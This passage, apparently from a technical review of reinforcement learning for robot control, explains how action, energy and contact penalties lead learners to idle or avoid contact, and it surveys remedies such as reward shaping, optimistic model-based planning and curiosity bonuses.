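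Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2019), in *The Problem with DDPG*, show how a learner can fail to use rewards it has already found. Their toy task has no action penalty, so it shows this failure separately from any effect of penalizing movement. An agent starts at the left end of a line, and any step to the left, however small, earns a reward and ends the episode. They replaced one action in ten with a random one, so every episode had at least a 5% chance of success on its first step.

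About 1% of runs still failed, and the outcome depended on when the agent first found the reward:

| First reward | Runs that learned the task |
|---|---|
| Within the first 50 steps | 100% |
| After the first 50 steps | 96% |
| Not within the first 1,600 steps | 87% |

Training on unrewarded data makes the network drift, often quickly, to an extreme policy such as always moving right at full speed. Moving right slightly more slowly also earns no reward, so the critic's estimate is flat around that action and provides no gradient to change the policy. The critic also values each next state by what the current policy would do there, so the reward for stepping left doesn't spread to other states.

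Matheron and colleagues tried giving the learner better data by switching to the optimal policy for collecting experience after 20,000 steps, but runs that were already stuck did not recover. Two changes to the algorithm each quickly brought success to 100%. One was to sample 100 actions and train the policy towards the one the critic rated highest. The other was to use soft actor-critic, whose policy remains random, so that training also takes account of actions around the most likely one.

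An effort penalty would probably make this lock-in worse. In the toy task, the critic is flat around a bad action, and small errors in the network sometimes create a slope that leads away from it. An effort penalty would give the critic a real slope toward the null action.

### Shaping and advice

A designer can add hints to the reward instead of waiting for the learner to reach the goal by chance. Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2019) compared three kinds of hints on Continuous Mountain Car in *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning*. They used an actor-critic learner with a Gaussian policy, whose network outputs both the mean and the variance. Every run ended either at the flag or motionless at the bottom of the valley.

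| Added reward | Runs that reached the flag |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Potential-based shaping | 20% |
| Look-ahead advice | 40% |
| Look-back advice | 100% |

The shaping potential was the car's horizontal position plus 2, so the car gained reward for moving towards the flag and lost it for moving away. This discouraged the car from backing up the other hill, which it has to do to gain momentum. Each method had ten runs, so the difference between 10% and 20% is a single run.

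Advice extends the potential to actions. Here it was 1 if the car pushed in the direction it was already moving and 0 otherwise, which is how one pumps a swing. The two versions differ in when they apply the correction that stops the hint from accumulating:

$$F_{\text{ahead}} = \gamma\,\phi(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t, a_t)$$

$$F_{\text{back}} = \phi(s_t, a_t) - \gamma^{-1}\phi(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

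Look-ahead advice depends on the next action, which an unskilled policy may choose badly, so a good push can receive a poor score. Look-back advice credits a push immediately and uses only actions the car has already taken. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this is why look-back advice worked better.

Ten successes out of ten is a strong result for so small a sample. But the hint contained most of the solution, and a designer who knows that much about a walking robot or a robot hand may not need trial and error to find the movement. The experiment is better evidence that the learner had lacked a reason to keep pushing until it reached the flag, since the reward for getting there was already large enough.

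### Planning on an optimistic model

A more general approach is to have the learner use its uncertainty to choose actions. Model-based algorithms learn to predict how the world responds to actions and use those predictions to choose a policy. With little data, many predictions are plausible, and the algorithm needs a rule for choosing among them. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2020) tested three rules on a pendulum that starts hanging down and has to swing up.

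Greedy planning picks the policy with the highest return averaged over all plausible models. Thompson sampling draws one plausible model at random and plans as if it were true. Optimistic planning picks the policy with the highest return in the most favourable plausible model. H-UCRL is a version of optimistic planning.

The reward was up to 1 point per step for keeping the pendulum nearly upright and nearly still. Very weak pushes had no penalty, and stronger ones subtracted up to the penalty weight, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.2. Episodes lasted 400 steps. Even with the full 0.2 penalty at every step, including while balancing, swinging up would score higher than hanging still as long as it took fewer than 320 steps, so hanging still is again only a local optimum.

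| Planning rule | No penalty | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Swings up | Sometimes swings up | Stays down |
| Thompson sampling | Swings up | Rarely swings up, even with more models | Stays down |
| Optimistic (H-UCRL) | Swings up | Swings up | Swings up |

Without a penalty, random variation was enough to find the swing-up. With one, greedy planning has the same problem as the random driver in the valley. Pushing incurs the same penalty in every plausible model, but the pendulum ends up upright in only a few of them. The average return of a swing-up is therefore below zero, and the planner does not push. It then collects no data about pushing, so its predictions about swing-ups remain as uncertain as before.

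Thompson sampling failed, which surprised the researchers. They represented the plausible models with five neural networks and drew one for each episode. A network might be favourable in one part of the swing-up and unfavourable in the next, but none was favourable throughout, so planning with any of them produced low returns even in simulation. Covering every combination of five predictions over ten steps would require $5^{10}$ networks, nearly ten million. Enlarging the set to 20, 50 or 100 networks produced a swing-up in one run out of five at a weight of 0.1 and in none at 0.2.

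H-UCRL combines the favourable predictions step by step. It predicts the next state as

$$s' = \mu(s,a) + \beta\,\Sigma(s,a)\,\eta.$$

In this formula, $\mu$ is the average prediction, $\Sigma$ measures the model's uncertainty, and $\beta$ sets how much optimism to allow. The planner chooses the real action $a$ and a set of imaginary controls $\eta$, between −1 and 1, that shift the prediction within its margin of error. The reward penalises $a$ but not $\eta$, so a planned swing-up can use the imaginary controls without penalty, and its planned return is high enough to outweigh the penalty on real pushes.

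The actual pendulum receives only the real pushes, so the first attempts usually fall short, but they produce data about the states along the planned route. As the uncertainty there shrinks, $\eta$ can help less, until the plan has to work with real pushes alone. After a single episode, the optimistic planner always found an imaginary swing-up, while the best of the five networks on its own gave a return of zero. Larger penalties still slowed learning because they led to plans with weaker pushes.

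On a cart with a hinged pole and a penalty weight of 0.2, H-UCRL found a swing-up by the fifth episode. Thompson sampling did so in only one run, after the thirty-fifth episode.

Optimism made no difference at any penalty weight on two simulated robot arm tasks, reaching for a target and pushing an object. Both tasks reward the arm for every reduction in distance. For a small push of size $a$, the gain from getting closer is proportional to $a$, while the penalty is proportional to $a^2$. A small enough push in the right direction therefore always earns more reward than it loses to the penalty, so staying still is not a local optimum. When the researchers changed the reaching task to reward the arm only near its target, H-UCRL again performed better, particularly at larger penalties.

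Sparse rewards can stall a planner even when effort is not penalized. In *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026), planners rewarded only when a pendulum was nearly upright never managed to swing it up and keep it there. Random variation was enough for Curi and colleagues when there was no penalty, but evidently it is not always enough. Adding a reward for empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions influence its future states, raised the success rate with every planning method tested.

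### Later optimistic methods

*Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Thompson Sampling* (Bayrooti, Ek and Prorok, 2024) addresses a weakness of H-UCRL, whose imaginary controls can take the plan to states that are rewarding but impossible to reach. H-UCRL also requires the designer to supply the reward formula. The paper's method, HOT-GP, learns to predict the next state and the reward together. It draws a reward from the upper part of the predicted range, then computes the next state that would most plausibly come with that reward.

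On the sparse reaching task, HOT-GP learned from much less data than MBPO, a standard model-based method, at all four penalty weights tested (0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5). It also beat a version of MBPO that was optimistic about rewards but did not connect them to states. At a weight of 0.1, the least optimistic setting of HOT-GP did slightly worse than the others, which suggests that learners need more optimism when movement is penalized.

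With the penalty at 0.3 or 0.5, the level of optimism hardly mattered. The penalty then made up as much as half of the overall reward, and much of the agent's exploration went to the penalty instead of the target. A learner that has to discover the whole reward can be optimistic about the wrong part of it, for instance by looking for actions with a lower penalty when it needs to look for the goal. H-UCRL avoids this because it is given the penalty in advance and is optimistic only about the environment's dynamics.

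A simpler method came from Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*. It plans with the average prediction and adds a bonus for uncertainty to the reward:

$$r(s,a) + \lambda\,\lVert\sigma(s,a)\rVert.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the model's uncertainty about what the action will do, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the bonus. With $\lambda = 0$, this is greedy planning. An unfamiliar push is worthwhile as long as its bonus exceeds its penalty, and the bonus fades as the model learns. Some robot-hand researchers use curiosity about contact, which works similarly.

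The method needs no imaginary controls, so it can work when the agent sees only camera images. The researchers added it to Dreamer, a widely used model-based algorithm. When actions were penalised, plain Dreamer explored too little, and the optimistic version scored much higher. On a real remote-controlled car, the method learned a difficult parking manoeuvre in 20 attempts.

*Optimistic World Models* (2026) also makes Dreamer more optimistic, and reports gains where rewards are sparse. On one swing-up task with a two-link pendulum, the average score rose from 8.4 to 34.6, but both scores are very low out of a possible 1,000. The comparison also concerns sparse rewards, not action costs. The evidence for optimism as a remedy for penalties therefore comes mainly from the three earlier studies, each done largely in simulation. Pessimistic critics, which some driving systems use, do the opposite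 by making untried actions look worse.

### When idling is the true optimum

All these methods search for the best policy under the reward as written. Curi and colleagues prove that H-UCRL's average shortfall from that policy goes to zero when the learned model is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a margin of error with each prediction. Their bound grows exponentially with the length of the episode, and the proof does not cover the neural networks used in most of their experiments. *Provably Correct Optimization and Exploration with Non-linear Policies* (2021) offers a similar guarantee for a method that adds a large bonus for unfamiliar actions and none for familiar ones. If idling is the best policy under the written reward, both guarantees imply that the learner will come to idle.

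A large enough penalty would make idling the best policy in Continuous Mountain Car. Without discounting, this happens once the penalty weight exceeds $100/E$, where $E$ is the smallest total of $a^2$ that gets the car to the flag in time. Better exploration would not help then, because idling would still be the best policy for an agent that had found the flag. Potential-based shaping would not help either, since it leaves the best policy unchanged.

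Kwiatkowski and colleagues' pedestrians, whose policies decayed from walking to standing, were in this position. Their case suggests testing a learner by starting it from a competent policy. If it keeps moving, the original problem was probably exploration. If it slows to a halt, the reward may be the cause, but an unstable learner can also lose a good policy, as some of the DDPG runs on Mountain Car did. Comparing the competent policy's return with the return from staying idle, under the same discount factor, helps to tell whether the reward or instability is responsible.

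## Effort penalties in walking robots

A legged robot has a dozen or more motors, and designers usually penalise their use in several ways at once, whereas the car in the valley has one engine and one effort penalty. Walking takes well-timed movement from most of the robot's motors, while standing takes hardly any. A robot that moves before it has learned to walk therefore incurs several penalties and gains little reward.

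In the reward that Hwangbo and colleagues settled on for ANYmal, the robot that just stood under high penalties, matching the commanded velocity earns up to 2.5 points per second. A robot that stands still when told to walk at 1 metre per second earns 0.18, so it could gain about 2.3 by walking perfectly. At full strength, the joint-speed penalty subtracts 0.03 times the square of each joint's speed in radians per second. If a robot early in training thrashes its legs, swinging all twelve joints at 3 radians per second, it loses 3.2 points per second, which it could avoid by standing still and which is more than it would gain by walking perfectly.

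ANYmal's policy commands joint positions, so the robot also begins training by standing. Its first attempts at walking therefore compete with a posture that already scores well. To counter this, the researchers started with weaker penalties and strengthened them during training.

### The velocity reward near a standstill

Hwangbo and colleagues limited the penalty for velocity error. If the penalty kept growing with the error, an untrained robot would be penalized so heavily at every step that falling, which ends the episode, would become the better choice. A bell-shaped reward avoids this because it levels off when the error is large. But a robot far below its commanded speed then gets almost no extra reward for speeding up a little.

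Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the bell curve $\exp(-\text{error}^2/0.25)$ to reward velocity tracking, with a weight of 1 for horizontal velocity and 0.5 for turning speed. Their open-source training code, legged_gym, became a starting point for other projects. Isaac Lab, a newer robot-training toolkit, includes the same function in *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards* but lets the designer set its width. Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Imitation Learning*, also use 0.25 for a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot of about 15 kg.

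A simple model shows what this curve does to a robot that has not yet moved. Let $c$ be the commanded speed and $v$ the actual speed, and suppose that walking incurs a penalty of $k$ for every metre. The reward per second is then

$$e^{-4(c-v)^2} - k\,v.$$

As the robot starts to move from a standstill, the first term rises at a rate of $8c\,e^{-4c^2}$ with speed. If $k$ is larger than this, any small increase in speed lowers the reward, so standing is at least a local optimum. If $k$ is also above a second threshold, standing is the global optimum.

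| Commanded speed (m/s) | Reward for standing | Gain from moving at 0.1 m/s | Gain from matching the command | Standing is a local optimum above $k$ = | Standing is the true optimum above $k$ = |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 1.47 | 1.65 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 1.05 |
| 1.5 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 1.00 | 0.0015 | 0.69 |

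The table shows gains before penalties are subtracted. When the robot is commanded to move at 0.5 metres per second, a clumsy first movement can lose 0.1 to penalties and still produce a net gain. At 1 metre per second, a penalty of 0.021 cancels the gain, even though walking properly would earn nearly the whole reward.

Slow and fast commands therefore produce different kinds of idling. At a commanded speed of 1 metre per second, any $k$ between 0.15 and 1.05 makes standing a local optimum, and the learner has to get through a range of worse speeds to find better ones. Below about 0.35 metres per second, standing is either the global optimum or not an optimum at all, whatever the value of $k$.

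In practice one policy has to follow many commands, which probably makes the problem milder, because a robot that learns to walk at 0.5 metres per second has learned most of what it needs to walk at 1. But the mix of commands also determines how much reward a robot gets for standing still. If forward velocity commands are spread evenly between −1 and 1 metre per second, a robot that never moves gets 44% of the maximum velocity reward.

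Ma and colleagues first trained their robot on forward speeds from 0 to 2 metres per second and sideways speeds of up to 0.5 metres per second. Standing still would have earned about 17% of the velocity reward. When they later added an energy penalty, they raised the minimum forward speed to 0.5 metres per second because they penalised energy per metre, which becomes erratic when the robot hardly moves. The change also cuts the share of the velocity reward earned by standing still to about 3.5%. Removing slow commands lowers the average reward for standing still, but it also removes the commands that reward an untrained robot's first movements. This did no harm here because the robot could already walk.

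### How small penalties add up

The 2021 reward from Rudin and colleagues has nine terms. Suppose a robot told to walk straight ahead at 1 metre per second manages its first 0.1 metres per second, but clumsily:

| Side effect of the movement | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Forward speed rises from 0 to 0.1 m/s | +0.021 |
| Body bobs up and down at 0.05 m/s | −0.010 |
| Body rolls or pitches at 0.4 radians per second | −0.008 |
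| Torque at all twelve joints rises from 10 to 12 newton-metres | −0.011 |
| Body turns off course at 0.1 radians per second | −0.020 |

None of these losses is large next to the 1.5 points available for following the command, but together they are more than twice the gain. The turning loss is easy to overlook because it comes from a reward. A standing robot with no command to turn receives the full 0.5 for turning correctly, and any wobble reduces that reward. If the command were 0.5 metres per second, the same clumsy movement would leave the robot about 0.11 better off.

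Humanoid rewards tend to contain even more such terms. *RuN* (2025), on the Unitree G1 humanoid, lists ten penalties, which cover leaning, body rotation, mechanical energy, two measures of abrupt action, joint acceleration, joint limits, departures from the default posture, sliding feet and hard footfalls. A robot standing still in its default posture avoids nearly all of them and also receives 1 point per step for not falling. It loses 0.1 points if a foot slides at 0.1 metres per second, and the same amount if a joint is half a radian from its default angle.

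In the training log in Arm's *Train a Humanoid Locomotion Policy with Isaac Lab on DGX Spark*, after 15 of 3,000 iterations, the humanoid was earning about 0.024 for following velocity and turning commands and losing 0.030 to just two penalties, on body rotation and joint acceleration. Episodes lasted only 61 steps on average, so the robot had probably not learned to stand yet. Once it could, standing still would remove most of those losses.

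*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning and Value Optimization for Challenging Quadruped Locomotion* (2025) describes a controller that has to place a robot's feet on a series of targets. The reward also encouraged the robot to keep its feet in place, avoid slipping and move smoothly. It could earn the maximum for all three by standing still, so the designers added another term to prevent this.

Some designers limit how far the total reward can fall. *Synaptic motor adaptation* (2023) replaces any negative total with zero, so that a robot can't improve its score by ending the episode early. This also limits how much a clumsy movement can lose. But because all bad movements then score the same, the learner gets no credit for making one slightly better. The paper notes that the reward needs more careful tuning at the start. *Fast and Efficient Locomotion via Learned Gait Transitions* (2021) instead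 cut the energy weight from 0.37 to 0.037 for one of its comparison controllers, which used so much energy early in training that its reward turned negative.

### A learner that cannot choose zero

These sums show that standing can score higher than clumsy walking, but they don't show that a learner gets stuck because it has the option of doing nothing. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) came close to isolating the effect of that option in a simulation experiment in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, which compared three kinds of policy. A Gaussian policy can apply any force up to the limit, a "bang-bang" policy always applies full force in one direction or the other, and a "bang-off-bang" policy can apply either full force or none.

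The tasks were swinging up a pole on a cart, walking on two legs and running on four. Each came in a version with frequent rewards and a sparse version. In the sparse walking task, for example, any step that would have earned less than half the maximum earned nothing. A third version added an action penalty to the sparse one:

$$r - 0.5\,\frac{\lVert a\rVert^2}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of motors and each action lies between −1 and 1. Full force at every motor costs 0.5 per step, when the task itself pays at most 1.

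With frequent rewards and no penalty, the Gaussian, bang-bang and bang-off-bang policies did about equally well. With sparse rewards and the penalty, only the bang-bang policy solved the tasks. The other two learned to minimise the penalty before they found the reward, and settled at a return of zero.

Full force incurs the same penalty in either direction, so a bang-bang policy loses 0.5 per step whatever it does, and the penalty doesn't favor either action. The bang-off-bang policy differs only in that it can also choose zero, which was enough to make it fail. The result also suggests that idling was only a local optimum, since a policy that earns more than half the available task reward has a positive total even if it always uses full force. Seyde and colleagues ran each setting only about four times, but the pattern held across all three tasks.

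Forcing a robot to use full power isn't a practical remedy, because it would wear out the hardware and is inefficient once the task is done. On a pendulum with an action penalty, the bang-bang policy kept incurring the penalty for full force while balancing, and the Gaussian policy received more reward.

Seyde and colleagues added action penalties to walking and running tasks with frequent rewards. The robots still learned to move, but the four-legged one scored lower on the original task. Frequent rewards also kept Colas and colleagues' simulated cheetah moving.

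The shape of the penalty also affects whether a robot moves at all. Seyde and colleagues use a standard result from control theory to work out the best action under several penalties. If a force $a$ brings a benefit of $b\,a$ and a penalty of $a^2$, the best force is $b/2$, which is small when $b$ is small but never zero. If the penalty is $|a|$ instead, the best force is zero until $b$ exceeds 1. A penalty on mechanical power, which is torque multiplied by joint speed, behaves like the $|a|$ penalty near a standstill. A standing robot's legs already exert torque to hold up its body, so the penalty rises in proportion to joint speed from the first movement.

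### Raising the energy weight

Several studies have varied the weight of the energy penalty, and they usually find that as it increases, a walking robot follows commands less accurately before it stops altogether. In *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), velocity errors grew with the weight, and training failed once the weight exceeded 10.

Ma and colleagues started with a robot that could already walk, with an average velocity error of about 0.1 metres per second. They raised the weight on the energy penalty as long as the error stayed within 0.01 metres per second of that. The weight could reach 0.6 on flat ground but only 0.1 on the roughest terrain, which had stairs up to 17 centimetres high.

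They then let the robot use simulated springs at the knees and thighs, which took over part of the motors' work. The tolerable weight rose to 2.0 on flat ground but stayed at 0.1 on the roughest terrain, where the springs helped much less. This fits the model above, in which $k$ is the energy weight multiplied by the energy used per metre. A weight that is harmless for an efficient robot can stop an inefficient one from walking. By the same logic, a robot that is still learning to walk tolerates a lower weight than a trained one, since it wastes more energy per metre.

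*Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion* (2024) reports that a single energy weight usually works only for a narrow range of commanded speeds. The paper divides the energy used by the distance covered, so that faster movement doesn't automatically bring a larger penalty. Such a formula still doesn't penalize standing still if it counts only mechanical work, because motionless joints do none.

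In *LoComposition* (2026), Kordos, Franz and colleagues describe a robot that barely walked under an energy penalty. They trained a Go2 on stairs, slopes and rough ground, with and without a map of the terrain ahead. Its velocity error was 0.19 metres per second with the map and 0.54 without it. Without the map, the robot covered too little ground, even on a flat test surface, for them to measure its energy use per metre. They argue that a robot that can see the terrain uses energy only where the ground requires it, while a blind robot must lift its feet high everywhere or risk tripping, both of which make walking less rewarding. But their main comparison has no blind robot trained without the energy penalty, so blindness alone may account for part of the failure.

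In some studies the weight hardly mattered. *Sim-to-Real* (2018), on a small four-legged robot called Minitaur, reports that learning worked over a wide range of energy weights, so the researchers did not tune theirs. Their reward was the distance covered minus 0.008 times the energy used, so moving scores better than standing whenever the robot uses less than $1/0.008 = 125$ joules per metre. Unlike the bell curve, this formula rewards the first centimetre per second as much as any later one, so a slow start carries no special disadvantage.

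Lower energy use can also be misleading, because a robot that climbs less may look more efficient. *Learning Energy-Efficient Air--Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain* describes five training runs that started from the same trained policy, with energy weights from 0 to 8. The researchers compared energy use only between episodes in which the robot had climbed the same number of steps. On that measure, energy fell from 740 to 505 joules per one-step climb. Reliability fell somewhat at low weights, then held steady until the penalty became large.

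Robots can save energy at the task's expense in ways other than standing still. Ma and colleagues had to penalise their robot for letting its body sink below standing height, because the energy penalty would otherwise have encouraged it to crawl. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), which describes tuning a four-legged robot's reward over many rounds of experiments, reports that adding torque and symmetry penalties made training unstable.

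### What the penalties are for

Removing the penalties would remove the incentive to stand still, but the resulting robots move badly. Kordos and colleagues' robot performed best on difficult terrain and followed commands most accurately when they left out the energy penalty. But it moved by bounding, and on flat ground it used about four times as much energy per metre as it did with the penalty. When they kept the energy penalty but removed the limits on torque, joint speed and similar quantities, the robot exploited flaws in the simulator. It broke at least one limit at a single joint in 53% of steps, compared with 0.5% for the full method, and they judged the result unfit for a real robot.

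Energy penalties can also replace detailed instructions about how to walk. *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (2021) uses a reward with just three parts, for moving forward, saving energy and staying alive, and reports that this reward was critical for realistic gaits in simulation. *Berkeley Humanoid* (2024) penalises large contact forces to protect the robot's gearboxes, and reports that limits on joint posture and motor commands prevented aggressive, dangerous motion.

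Seyde and colleagues' results are less favourable to penalties. Without penalties, even Gaussian policies tended to switch between full force in one direction and full force in the other, which can damage real machines. But penalties made the gaits only slightly more robust when the researchers disturbed the simulated robots with noisy, delayed or missing sensor readings. Penalties therefore mainly reduce wear and energy use and improve safety on hardware, and they will seem only harmful in a simulator that doesn't model these effects.

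A robot that learns to walk instead of standing still can perform very well under penalties. ANYmal's learned walking controller averaged 8.2 newton-metres of torque, compared with 11.7 for the best earlier controller on the same commands, and it used about 20% less mechanical power. A second controller, trained for speed, reached 1.5 metres per second on the real robot, up from the previous record of 1.2. Hwangbo and colleagues ran their policies on the robot for more than three months without modifying them.

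## Contact penalties in robot hands and arms

A walking robot touches the ground whatever it does, but a robot hand can avoid all contact by staying away from the object. Most manipulation tasks require contact, and a learner's first contacts are usually clumsy. If the learner is penalised for hard contact and rewarded only for finishing the task, it receives many penalties before its first success, and it can avoid them all by holding the hand in the air.

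Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem on the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a five-fingered robot hand with 20 motors that pull on tendons. The tendons make the hand prone to wear, so gentle movement protects both the hand and the object. The task was to press a block with a force of more than 5 newtons, roughly the weight of a half-litre bottle of water. Success earned 1 point, the only task reward, and ended the episode.

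### A penalty for sudden force

Huang and colleagues define the impact at a fingertip as the increase in sensed force from one time step to the next:

$$m_t = \max(0,\, f_{t+1} - f_t).$$

They defined impact as the increase in force because a robot pushing a heavy object with 20 newtons is more likely to damage something if the force arrives in a fraction of a second than if it builds up over several seconds. A steady push has no impact under this definition, however hard it is.

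Every useful touch involves some impact, so the penalty leaves small impacts nearly free. For each fingertip it is

$$p = \bigl(1 - a(m)\bigr)\,m, \qquad a(m) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{2(m-2)}}.$$

The function $a$ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that here falls from nearly 1 for light touches to nearly 0 for hard ones. The penalty is 0.12 for an impact of 1 newton and 2.64 for an impact of 3 newtons.

Gentle pressing scores higher than idling under this reward. If one finger builds up 5 newtons in equal steps of $m$, the penalties add up to $5(1 - a(m))$, ignoring sideways forces and discounting. This total is less than the 1 point for success as long as each step adds less than about 1.3 newtons. The hand acts 20 times per second, so it can reach 5 newtons this gently in about a fifth of a second.

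For an untrained hand, idling is a local optimum because a single 3-newton tap loses more reward than two successes would earn, and a careful press that stops at 4 newtons loses a little reward and gains none.

Huang and colleagues trained a simulated hand five times with each reward. The hand learned quickly with the task reward alone, but it hit the block hard. When they added an impact penalty, it avoided all contact and never learned the task.

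### Curiosity about the penalty

A curiosity bonus, a common way to encourage exploration, rewards the agent for outcomes that its model predicted badly. Huang and colleagues first gave the bonus for surprises in the hand's dynamics, but the hand still failed to learn the task. Five neural networks predicted the next joint positions, joint speeds and touch readings, and the bonus was larger when they had given the actual outcome a lower probability.

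Runs without any task reward suggest why. With this bonus alone, the hardest impact in an episode was typically between 5 and 15 newtons. Adding the impact penalty brought it below 5 newtons, but the hand explored unusual postures and made little contact with the block. With 24 degrees of freedom, the hand can keep earning the bonus for a long time by moving in mid-air in ways its model fails to predict.

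The version that worked gave the bonus only for surprises about the penalty itself. Five networks predicted the size of the penalty, $p$, from the current state and action. The surprise $S$ is the negative logarithm of the probability density that their combined prediction gave to the actual penalty. The bonus is

$$b(p)\,(S + p) \quad \text{if } p > 0, \qquad 0 \quad \text{otherwise},$$

where $b$ is another sigmoid, close to 1 for small penalties and close to 0 for large ones. Subtracting the penalty $p$ from the bonus leaves

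$$b(p)\,S - \bigl(1 - b(p)\bigr)\,p.$$

The table works this out for one of the settings they tried, in which $b$ falls to one half at a penalty of 2.

| Impact (newtons) | Original penalty | Weight on surprise | Penalty that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 2.64 | 0.22 | 2.07 |
| 5 | 4.99 | 0.003 | 4.97 |

A light touch now earns a bonus for surprise with almost no penalty, while a hard blow is still penalized almost in full. A hand that touches nothing gets no bonus, because the bonus applies only when there is a penalty. The researchers switched the bonus on after 20,000 training steps, once the networks could make reasonable predictions.

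With this bonus, the hand learned as quickly as it did without an impact penalty and pressed gently. The bonus resembles those used in optimistic exploration, but it directs the learner toward contact instead of everything unfamiliar.

Curiosity may not be the only reason the bonus reduced avoidance. The bonus also cancels most of the penalty for moderate impacts, reducing the penalty for a 2-newton impact from 1 to 0.12. This weaker penalty might have prevented some of the avoidance by itself, but Huang and colleagues did not test it without the surprise term.

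They repeated the experiment on a real hand and a foam block, with three runs of each kind and 25,000 training steps. Curiosity about the penalty again led to faster learning and lower impacts. With curiosity about its own dynamics, the hand kept exploring them and struggled to learn the task.

### Fragile objects

A task can teach avoidance even without a separate contact penalty. In a harder version of the pressing task, any impact above 3 newtons broke the block, which ended the episode with a reward of −0.5. Success now earned 5. Trying to press the block is worthwhile if the success rate $p$ satisfies

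$$5p - 0.5(1 - p) > 0,$$

which requires only one success in every eleven attempts. Yet the task reward alone never taught the hand to do it. The policies broke the block a few times early on and learned to stay away from it.

The impact penalty helped here. The task reward is the same for a touch of 1 newton as for one of 2.9 newtons, since neither breaks the block. The impact penalty is smaller for the lighter touch, which teaches the learner that gentler contact is safer. Policies with both the penalty and curiosity about the penalty learned the task fastest, and did so most consistently on the real hand.

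In *Sim-to-Real Gentle Manipulation of Deformable and Fragile Objects*, Ikemura, Dong and colleagues (2025) found a clear case of contact avoidance in a task where a simulated arm with a two-fingered gripper had to pick up a piece of tofu or push it to a target. The reward included up to 0.3 per step for being close to the tofu and a penalty that grew with the square of the stress inside it. They ran three seeds of each variant.

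| Training for the pick-up task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No stress penalty | 90% |
| Stress penalty | 0% |
| Stress penalty, after practice on a rigid object | 90% |
| Stress penalty, with 20 human demonstrations | 97% |

With the penalty alone, the gripper did not touch the tofu. The reward for closeness did not help, because a gripper can collect most of it by hovering. But with demonstrations, the learner reached 97% success under the same penalty, so avoidance was very likely a local optimum.

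Success at pushing fell much less, from 83% to 72%. The squared penalty explains the difference. An arm trained without the penalty produces stresses that would incur at most about 1.3 per step when picking up and 0.09 when pushing. A clumsy grasp can therefore lose several times the reward for closeness, while a clumsy push loses less than a third of that reward.

The stress penalty was still useful. When Ikemura and colleagues had a real arm pick up a wet foam block, the policy trained without the penalty squeezed out 42% of the water, while the policy trained with the penalty and demonstrations squeezed out 10%. Both policies succeeded in all ten attempts.

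### Leaving room for the contact a task needs

Many designers penalise only force above a limit. *FORGE* (2024), a method for assembly tasks such as inserting parts, subtracts

$$\beta \max(0,\, F - F_{\text{limit}}),$$

where $F$ is the contact force and $\beta$ the penalty weight. The policy receives the limit as an input, so one policy can work with several limits. *GentleHumanoid* (2025), which trains a humanoid to touch people and objects softly, adds a tolerance of 10 newtons above its safety limit before the penalty applies, to keep the policy from "becoming overly conservative".

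A force limit removes the penalty for light contact, and *ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025) goes further by rewarding it. A simulated arm picks small objects from a person's open palm, where some contact with the hand is unavoidable. The safety term is 0 without contact and 50 minus the force in newtons with it, so a touch of 10 newtons adds 40 to the reward and only a force above 50 newtons incurs a penalty. Adding this term cut the share of episodes with forces above 50 newtons from 52% to 13%, and further terms for smooth and gradual approach brought it to 0.2%.

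Doubling only the safety term's weight produced "overly conservative motions". This was probably not because idling earned more reward, since reaching the object earned a bonus of 500, far more than the penalty for any plausible force.

Nguyen, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, penalise too little force as well as too much. Their policy adjusts commands from a planner or human operator when the robot meets resistance. If a command would push the robot into a surface, the reward sets a target force at least 1 newton below the limit. It subtracts 0.02 for every newton of error in either direction, and another 0.02 for every newton above the limit. With a limit of 2 newtons, the highest target is 1 newton. At that target, a robot hovering just off the surface loses 0.02 per step, one pressing with 1 newton loses nothing, and one pressing with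 3 newtons loses 0.06.

On a real two-armed robot, this policy lifted a box even when the commands placed each hand 17.5 centimetres inside it. A conventional controller failed at that depth, and the arms shook violently.

Vulin, Christen and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Learning of Robot Manipulation Tasks via Tactile Intrinsic Motivation*, rewarded touch instead of penalizing it. Once the forces the robot has sensed during an episode total 10 newtons, it receives a reward of 0.25 at every remaining step, in addition to 0.75 whenever the object is at its goal. The robot learned to push, slide and lift objects faster than with earlier methods.

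Because the reward doesn't grow with further contact, the robot has no reason to keep touching the object for its own sake. But one sharp blow reaches the threshold sooner than a series of light touches, so the reward doesn't encourage the robot to be gentle. It also creates another point at which the robot can stop acting, since a robot that touches the object once and then does nothing receives 0.25 per step.

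Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Leverage Compliance*, penalise the direction of a push instead of contact itself. They trained a real arm to join electrical connectors, using a controller that gives way when it meets resistance. One penalty applies when the policy keeps pushing against a high sideways force, but not when it backs off or moves across the force. Another applies whenever the policy pushes while the controller is giving way.

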